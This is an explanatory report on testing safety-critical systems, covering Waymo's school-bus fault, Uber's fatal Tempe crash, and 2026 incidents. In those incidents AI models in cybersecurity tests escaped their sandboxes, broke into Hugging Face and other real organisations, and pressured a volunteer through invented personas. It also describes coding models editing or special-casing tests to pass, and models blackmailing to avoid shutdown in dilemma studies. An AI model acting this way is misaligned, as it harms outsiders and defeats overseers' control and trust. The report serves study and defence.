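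The fault could have remained hidden even if it had led to some crashes. The faulty version was in broad use for about nine weeks, which is 18 million miles at two million miles a week. At Waymo's average rate, the expected number of crashes with serious injury over that distance is 0.2. If the fault had tripled the rate, the expected number would have been 0.6, with a 55% chance of none. Those 18 million miles are also less than 7% of the total that Waymo now publishes.

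Other problems also don't appear in crash statistics. The city of Austin has recorded 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including cars that blocked traffic or ignored police officers, but it recorded only two collisions involving self-driving cars in 2024. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a shooting in which three people died. A police officer moved the car within two minutes, and officials said the delay had no significant effect on the response.

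The bus cameras worked because they recorded the dangerous behaviour itself, whether or not anyone was hurt. Waymo's engineers had defined what the cars should do around buses and written the software, so a mistaken assumption could have affected both the software and the tests. The school district owned the cameras and judged Waymo's cars by the law that applied to everyone. It had installed the cameras to catch human drivers, not to test Waymo.

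### How the fault and the repair passed Waymo's tests

School buses are a foreseeable hazard, and Waymo had already written software for them. The trouble came from a conflict between two sensible aims. A car should stay still for a bus that is loading children, but it should also avoid blocking a bus that is about to pull away. Separate tests of these behaviours could both pass. The conflict appeared only when the new prediction software wrongly predicted what a stopped bus would do next.

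Waymo may not have tested the August release with these conditions combined, or its simulated buses may not have caused the prediction errors that real ones did. The recall report doesn't show which. The scoring may also have mattered. Waymo's published collision-avoidance method measures collisions and serious injuries, so a simulated car that rolled past a bus without touching anyone would have scored well. Waymo uses other methods too, but the collision-avoidance method could have caught the fault only if the scenario had put a child in the car's path.

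Waymo gave little detail about how it validated the November update, so any explanation of why it passed is also partly inference. The update stopped the car from giving priority to clearing the way for a bus. If engineers tested mainly for that cause, the update could have passed while other causes remained. Some of Atlanta's cases began in May, months before the August release, so there was probably more than one cause from the start. In the January case, a separate cause led to the same violation, and the session with the seven buses suggests that Waymo still had to learn how the buses' signals appeared to its cars' sensors.

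The pass mark may also have been too low. After the update, Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But human drivers are a poor standard, since Austin's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the camera programme. Software could beat that record and still illegally pass a bus every few weeks. The school district instead wanted a guarantee that the cars would obey the law.

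Philip Koopman, an American researcher on the safety of self-driving cars, doubts that Waymo had shown it met even the lower standard. By January 2026 the company was saying it was "invested in demonstrating" performance better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman pointed out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that this wording suggests the cars already do better, without claiming it.

The test may also have been too small. A few hundred simulated encounters without a mistake would not rule out one that happens once in 1,000, and a large fleet would soon make such a mistake on the road.

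### A safer driver that missed a danger to children

Waymo's supporters can fairly describe this as testing that worked. The company's cars have had about 840 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its monitoring detected a case of a car passing a school bus on the same day the public first heard of one, and within six weeks engineers had found a cause and prepared an update. The sensors that detect pedestrians kept working while the cars passed the buses, and no child was hit. If Waymo had stopped driving during school hours, some passengers would have ridden with human drivers, who crash more often and also pass stopped buses.

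Waymo's critics can point out that the danger was to children, that anyone could have predicted it, and that Waymo's tests failed to catch it before the software reached thousands of cars. A television station and a school district then provided much of the evidence of how often it happened. Waymo declared the problem solved too early and kept its cars driving during school hours as more evidence came in. Pickford complained that "the Waymos were not learning", and noted that about 98% of motorists who got one ticket in the first semester did not get a second.

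That comparison is unfair in one way, because one motorist meets far fewer school buses than a whole fleet does. But unlike individual motorists, the fleet's cars all run the same software, so one mistake can appear in every city at once. A ticket for one car doesn't correct the others, which can keep making the mistake until engineers find the cause and issue an update that works.

The crash record shows how dangerous the cars are on average, which was the first group's question. It doesn't settle the second group's question of whether Waymo should have kept driving near school buses while it knew of a particular danger there. Waymo only half met the standard of catching a danger before it causes harm. It found the hazard before anyone was injured by it and changed the software in response, but it didn't change where or when the cars drove.

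Waymo has since shown that it can limit its service. In 2026, after problems around construction zones on freeways, its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until engineers could find and deal with the causes. According to NHTSA (2026), the company began updating the cars on 16 June and returning them to the freeways on 25 June. Austin's school district had asked for a similar restriction, for about eight hours each school day.

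## Tests that harmed people outside them

Waymo's cars were already carrying passengers when they passed the school buses, and they hit no children. Developers also test systems they know are unfinished, sometimes among people who never agreed to take part. One of Uber's test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In 2026, AI models broke into the computers of uninvolved organisations during cybersecurity tests.

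### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), was pushing her bicycle across North Mill Avenue at a point without a crosswalk. The road was lit and had a 45 mph limit. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software was coming towards her. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

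The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
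| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, in turn | Along the next lane and nowhere, in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Radar detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, and the car tracked her until it hit her. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was moving across the road. If a classification lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would move as such objects usually do, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane meant along the lane.

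The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, that might not have been enough, because Uber had made no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software could sometimes predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that was no longer possible, and only hard braking could have helped. Uber had built in a one-second delay before any hard braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software was supposed to check the hazard during that second while the operator took over, but the car didn't warn the operator that the delay had begun.

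When the delay ended, the car was 0.2 seconds from Herzberg. It still didn't brake hard, because Uber allowed emergency braking only if it would prevent the collision altogether. Instead, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

The car was going 43 mph at the start of those last 1.2 seconds and covered about 22 metres in that time. If it had braked over that whole distance instead of delaying, at the 7 metres per second squared that Uber's software allowed at most, it would have reached her at roughly 18 mph. The true figure would be somewhat higher because real brakes take a moment to build up force.

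The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and last looked down six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs.

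The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's set-up switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 ways Herzberg might have crossed the road. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. That simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, staged the scene on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle. The standard car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

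### What Uber could have found first

A risk analysis should have identified pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks as a hazard, since Uber already knew about them. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Uber had trained the operators for this hazard on a closed course, with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, but had not prepared its software for it.

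Before driving on public roads, a test-first team would have sent a dummy with a bicycle across the car's path at night and failed the software if the car didn't slow down. Uber could also have used simulation. When it later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking in time to avoid her. Uber had changed that software after the crash, so the result is weak evidence about other dangers, but it shows that the scene was practical to simulate.

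Uber could also have foreseen that an operator might not pay attention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed video from inside its cars and caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It dismissed nine of them. But supervisors seldom looked at the video unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's, although she had completed the route 73 times. Psychologists have long known that people watch an automatic system less carefully when it rarely fails, which they call automation complacency. Uber still cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, which let it run more cars.

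Each of Uber's choices looks more reasonable if someone is watching the road. The braking delay gave the operator time to act, and she could make up for the missing emergency brake. But the protections all depended on her, so they failed together when she looked at her phone. Three testing methods with a shared blind spot have the same problem. An engineer using FMEA, the component-by-component method that Kelo used, could have found this dependence by asking what would happen if the operator looked away for six seconds. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager.

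Uber's record on that route also could not have shown that the car was safe. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles, which is about 0.2% of the 275 million miles without a death that the RAND calculation requires.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then its software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it accounted for the possibility that people could cross anywhere. It also braked hard without the delay, even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though the car has more time to judge a hazard at 25 mph than at 45.

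Uber and Volvo solved the conflict over radar and braking within nine months of the crash, so Volvo's emergency braking system now stayed on. Two people rode in each car, and a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds. Uber also created a safety department separate from its developers, and any employee could ask for testing to stop.

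### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

AI companies test whether their models could help criminals attack computer systems, so that they can add suitable safeguards before release. In a common exercise called capture the flag, a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. Testers often switch off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure what the underlying model can do.

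On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond such a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got online by exploiting previously unknown weaknesses. They then searched other organisations' systems for the answers to the test. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. The models also got into four accounts on other services.

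The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had broken into three organisations during tests the company ran with an outside company, Irregular. In the most serious case, the made-up company in the exercise had the same name as a real website. Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another case, Mythos 5 published harmful software, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into that company's systems.

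The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in its own exercise. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a model invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

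On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) added a fourth set of tests, which Irregular had run on OpenAI's models. The name of a fictional target again matched that of a real website, and a model broke into the real site.

| Test | Outsiders affected | Start of the activity | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and four accounts elsewhere | Hugging Face breached from 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, on 19 July |
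| Anthropic with Irregular | Three organisations | April for the earliest case | Anthropic, on 23–24 July |
| Irregular, on OpenAI's models | One website | Not published | Irregular, by 29 July |
| AISI | Software volunteers and users of GitHub, a site for sharing code | 25 July | AISI, on 28 July |

### Who noticed, and how late

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security alert. The day after the alert, OpenAI connected it to the intrusion. OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed a model using the internet without permission and leaving messages where other models could find them. In early July, the models overloaded an internal system and caused an outage. The security team repaired the system and removed some of the models' access, but the leaders handling the outage didn't know what the other team had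 seen in May. OpenAI then restarted the cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI had found the hazard by late May but hadn't understood it, so it did not stop the tests. The company has said it should have responded sooner to some early signals. The models' written reasoning would have helped. OpenAI already automatically monitored such reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It later ran its current monitors on the records and calculated that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This test favours the monitors, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident.

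Anthropic took much longer to notice its cases, the earliest of which dates from April, about three months before the review. Two of the three organisations had not detected anything when Anthropic contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. The evidence had been in the test records, much as the video of Uber's operator had been on file. Once Anthropic searched the records for signs of internet access, it found all three cases in two days.

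AISI was faster. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from AISI's general network monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the test itself as it ran.

### What went wrong in the set-up

The barriers around the tests failed in different ways. OpenAI's models broke through a barrier that the company had tested. In the Irregular tests, someone had left the internet connection open. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company checked. Irregular also tested OpenAI's models in that environment, so the mistake affected tests of two competing companies' models. AISI left the connection open on purpose so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. It had decided that the risk was acceptable for earlier models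 and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved.

In several cases the task was also impossible, or seemed to be. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in its test. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones the models discussed in messages to each other during the Hugging Face incident. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its limits, though models also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. Two of Anthropic's three cases began when a model could not reach its practice target. An impossible task may tell testers little about a model's skill and give the model a reason to go outside the test.

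Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, which helped lead them to mistake the real world for a test, the opposite of evaluation awareness. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its software on the real internet would be a real attack, then concluded that the internet it could see was fake. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but carried on. The third model, which was unreleased, broke in but stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic sees a hint that newer models behave better, but three cases with different tasks are too few to establish that.

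In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it put more of the blame on the models. It wrote that they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The later account seems more convincing because AISI had deliberately given its models internet access, so a forgotten connection can't explain what they did. AISI is still unsure, though, how far its models believed the people they deceived were fictional.

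Most of this information comes from the organisations that ran the tests, which have an interest in how the incidents look. Outside reviewers have examined part of it. METR and Redwood Research, both independent research groups, published an investigation of OpenAI's models on the same day as OpenAI's report. Anthropic and AISI also planned reviews with METR.

### What the testers changed

OpenAI locked away the research model and delayed some of its most advanced training. It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in all training and tests where the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Such rules might have prevented the restart in July. It has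 also begun rewarding models in training for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had mostly relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its cybersecurity tests and built a monitor that can block a suspicious action before it happens, end the task and alert a person. It also asked outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules:

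- Keep the test off the internet by default, and check this before every test.
- Confirm that the task is possible.
- State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that there is no access.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes beyond the limits.

Before a test, Anthropic also wants the model to try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access each time and is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable.

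### The price of realism

Uber tested on public roads because real streets contain things that engineers forget to simulate. AISI allowed internet access for a similar reason, and its test showed a model trying to manipulate real people in a way AISI had never seen before. A sealed exercise with no people in it might not have shown this. But the realism that reveals such behaviour also puts people at risk from it. A dummy on a test track could have revealed the fault in Uber's software without killing anyone.

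Testers increase the danger further when they remove protections to study a system on its own. Uber's car lacked a protection found in the ordinary Volvo it was built from, which would have braked for Herzberg. The AI models also ran without safeguards that customers' versions have. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, its models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. Anthropic believes that its normal safeguards would have blocked its models' actions. A system can therefore be more dangerous during a safety test than after release, so testers need other protections to replace the ones they remove.

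A sealed environment protects outsiders from these models less well than a test track protects them from a car, because a car doesn't look for a way out. A test of hacking ability also tests the barrier around it, and that barrier is most likely to fail with the most capable models, which testers most need to understand. One alternative is to simulate the tools as well. In later experiments, Anthropic had another language model make up the result of every action, so there was no real system to attack.

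Testers can also increase realism in steps, deciding before each one whether to proceed. Uber could have started with simulation, then used dummies on a closed course, then driven slowly on a few streets with two operators. Each step needs its own risk analysis, covering people outside the test as well as the system's future users.

### The European rules on testing

The EU's AI Act regulates both the results of testing and how companies carry it out. A rule like Article 9, which requires risk-guided tests and thresholds set in advance, would have made it hard for Uber to justify ignoring people who cross outside crosswalks. But a company could meet such a rule and still run a dangerous test, so Article 60 sets rules for how companies test in real-world conditions.

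Article 60 sets conditions for testing high-risk systems in the real world before release. A company must submit a plan to the national authority and get its approval, and the test can normally last no more than six months. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The European Commission's *Recital 141* explains that such tests can speed up development, but that the law must provide guarantees because of the possible consequences for individuals.

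The Act's *Annex IX* (2024), reproduced on the website Springlex, lists what a company must register, including who is running the test and what the system is for. *Article 76* (Springlex, 2024) gives national authorities powers to check that the test follows the rules. Under *Article 61* (Springlex, 2024), people must freely agree to take part after the company has told them about the test's aims and conditions.

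These conditions suit a program that ranks job applications better than they suit a car. An applicant can agree to take part and an employer can ignore a bad ranking, but nobody can ask consent from everyone who might cross a road or reverse a collision. Legislators wrote Article 60 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. Separate safety laws cover products such as cars, and *Article 60a*, added in 2026, lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in such products. States that allow the tests must adopt their own frameworks for them.

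Companies also have longer to prepare for Article 9, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, the requirements will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers from 2 August 2028.

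The postponement does not settle what the Act requires of OpenAI and Anthropic, because makers of general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce risks. It is harder to say whether the Act covers their tests at all. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test car on a public road is clearly in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that its test was laboratory research, since it had meant to keep the models inside a closed environment. But the models spent days in another company's systems, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not a pre-release model.

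On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the research exemption. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. In October the Commission had asked both companies for details, including whether the break-ins affected any organisation in the EU. It publicly confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

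## Coding models that pass the tests without doing the task

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to look for the answers to a test. Few models go that far, but coding models often find simpler ways to pass a test without doing the task. This is a problem for test-first development, in which designers take a pass as a sign that the program does what they wanted.

### How a test becomes a target

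A test written in advance is a proxy for what its author wants. The parcel robot's speed test, for example, is meant to ensure that the robot travels no faster than 0.8 metres per second. If the test checks only the speed the software reports, a program could pass by capping the reported number while the robot goes faster. A human programmer would normally see that this defeats the test's purpose.

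Developers train many coding models with reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that pass the tests and makes similar attempts more likely. If a shortcut passes the same tests as a real solution, training rewards both. Researchers call the result reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend.

Suppose a model tries a shortcut on 10 of 1,000 attempts, and the shortcut always passes the tests. If 10% of the 990 honest attempts also pass, training rewards 99 honest solutions and 10 shortcuts. Shortcuts make up 1% of all attempts but 9% of the rewarded ones. If 90% of the honest attempts had passed, shortcuts would be only about 1% of the rewarded attempts. Training therefore favours shortcuts most on tasks that the model rarely solves honestly.

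### Tests that no correct program can pass

Reward hacking is hard to measure with ordinary tests, because a cheat and a correct solution both pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem with tests that contradict the task. It takes hard programming puzzles from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and repairs to real software from the benchmark SWE-bench, then uses a language model to alter their tests in two ways. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong, as if a test of addition required 2 + 2 to equal 5. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5.

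The researchers told the models to follow the written task, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any model that passed the altered tests had therefore broken these instructions. The researchers also discarded any software repair whose known correct solution still passed the altered tests. This and other checks left 349 repairs, alongside 103 puzzles.

The table gives the share of one-off repair tasks that each model passed, and so cheated on.

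| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

GPT-5 cheated less often on the conflicting repairs than on the one-off repairs, at 54%, while o3 cheated more often, at 49%. Models cheated less on the puzzles, which are much smaller than the repairs. GPT-5 passed only three of the 103 one-off puzzles (2.9%).

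Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that behaved differently during testing or interfered with how the test compared answers. The Claude models mostly edited tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

These tasks are artificial. The rates measure how often a model cheats when it can't pass honestly, not how often it cheats in everyday work. The researchers told the models whether to trust the written description or the test. In a real project, without such an instruction, a programmer might sensibly trust the test because the description may be out of date.

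### What reduced the cheating

The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated on the conflicting puzzles. Zhong and colleagues tried four versions, all of which told the model not to change the tests. With the two loosest, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the puzzles. The strictest, which told the model to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task, cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% and o3's to 33%. On the repairs, stricter wording helped much less, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

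When models could end a repair task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less.

Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks because they had less information. Making the tests read-only instead restored performance on those tasks and stopped models from editing the tests. This helped most with Opus 4.1, which relied on editing tests to cheat, but it didn't stop models from writing code that treated the tests as special cases.

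On average, giving models several attempts, with feedback after each failure, raised success on the original repairs from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes similar behaviour on tasks that models could have done without cheating. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. In the second set, the model could see the scoring code, which may have made cheating easier or suggested the idea. METR's human testers could earn money for high scores, yet METR knew of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

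After o3 had produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten, so a failure to understand the task doesn't explain the plan. METR also added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| Instruction added | Runs with a plan to cheat |
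|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |

Each row covers only 20 runs, so chance could explain the differences between them, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. In *ImpossibleBench*, too, forbidding changes to the tests did little until the researchers gave the model an acceptable alternative. The two studies used different tasks, but they suggest that a model needs a permitted way to fail. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI decided to reward models for stopping when a task is broken, which follows the same reasoning.

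### Rates in newer models

The newest models can have much lower rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that specialises in them, includes a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results of 25 scenarios. These are the rates for four models that the company reported on in November 2026:

| Model | Runs in which the model cheated |
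|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |

These figures don't show how much models have improved since *ImpossibleBench*, because Gray Swan used different tasks. Even at the lowest rate, a company that gave Astra 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect it to cheat on about 80 of them.

A model that rarely cheats on ordinary tasks may cheat more on harder ones. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models that almost never cheated on standard tasks did so more often on difficult versions. Thaman also found that simple changes to make the test environment harder to exploit cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, without reducing task success. That implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

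Cheating can also make other measurements unreliable. According to Rogero, METR found in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR therefore did not treat the results as a reliable measure of what the model could do.

### When tests written first do help

Tests can still help a coding model that is trying to do the task, because they make a vague request more precise. *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 100 programming tasks, each of which was to write a class (a group of related functions that share data). The models received tests for every function, ran them as they worked, and could repair each function up to three times.

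The researchers graded the finished classes with tests the models had not seen, so the models could not have raised their scores just by fitting the tests they saw. Compared with the best method that didn't use tests, the share of completely correct classes rose by 12 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model, and the highest share was 71%.

The researchers first corrected the benchmark's confusing descriptions and faulty tests, so the study shows what tests can do when the specification is clear. Their method also determined the best order for writing the functions, which may account for some of the gain.

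Test-driven methods can also improve larger programs. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), two coding agents built 20 web applications, and every test-driven method gave better average results than working without one. But when a weaker model ran the process, mistaken test results led it to repair working code, and it ran out of attempts before it reached the real faults.

Telling a model to work test-first may not help on its own. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) gave a small coding model 100 real software problems. Without special instructions, its changes broke 6.1% of the tests that had passed before. Telling it to write tests first raised that to 9.9%. When they also gave it a list of existing tests related to the code, the figure fell to 1.8%.

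Those percentages depend heavily on a few changes that broke many tests, however. One change that broke 352 tests accounts for more than the entire increase, and improvements on two problems account for nearly all of the reduction. The share of changes that broke at least one test stayed between 30% and 33%. The study is therefore weak evidence that test-first instructions do harm, or that the list prevents it.

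In *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, a survey of 87 works, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out that supplying tests also gives a model more information about the task. Better results therefore don't prove that writing the tests first helped. Experiments with human programmers also left it unclear whether writing tests before code makes a difference.

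### What held-out tests add

A held-out test is one that developers hide from the model and keep out of the building process until they want to judge the finished program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tests reveal by giving coding agents 30 large tasks, including building a database and an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. The held-out tests used the same features in combination, as a real user would, and added no requirements beyond the written specification.

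Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Its features worked separately but failed when a query combined them. The researchers count this gap as reward hacking, though they acknowledge it was not deliberate. Perhaps it is better to say that the visible score made the program look better than it was.

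Deliberate cheating was rare but could be extreme. One agent was supposed to build a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, but instead it stored the correct outputs for the visible tests and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The program managing the run chose the fake compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests.

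Showing the agents more tests did not reliably solve the problem. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 percentage points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points. A team that adds every failure to the visible tests will still need tests the agent hasn't seen.

Held-out tests are less useful for proving that a model cheated, since code with an honest mistake fails them too. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model judge was very good at recognising clear cases of cheating on fairly short programming problems, and that held-out tests added little. In *ImpossibleBench*, such judges caught 86–89% of cheating on short puzzles but only 42–65% on the larger repairs, partly because they accepted plausible excuses for code that contradicted the task. Developers therefore have good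 reason to use both held-out tests and model judges for large programs.

A test also stops being held out if the model can find the answers. In a June 2026 review that Rogero describes, the coding-tool company Cursor judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions on one benchmark came from retrieving a known answer. When Cursor blocked the routes to those answers, the model's score fell by 14.1 percentage points, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell by 20.7.

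### Training a model on its safety tests

Developers can improve a model's score on a safety test much as they can on a coding test, by training it on similar cases. That training may not make the model behave better in other situations.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested models with fictional dilemmas in which the model has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average.

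The researchers wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that avoided the unethical option. They then tried responses that also explained the ethical reasons for doing so. Finally, they trained the model on a quite different set of conversations, in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes.

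| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good choices | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, choices with reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, choices with reasons | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on them also did best overall on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. The researchers report that training directly on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. They consider such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

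Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After Anthropic trained it on similar dilemmas, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those dilemmas.

The quality of the reasoning seems to matter as well as the subject. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice conversations to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's written account of how its models should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

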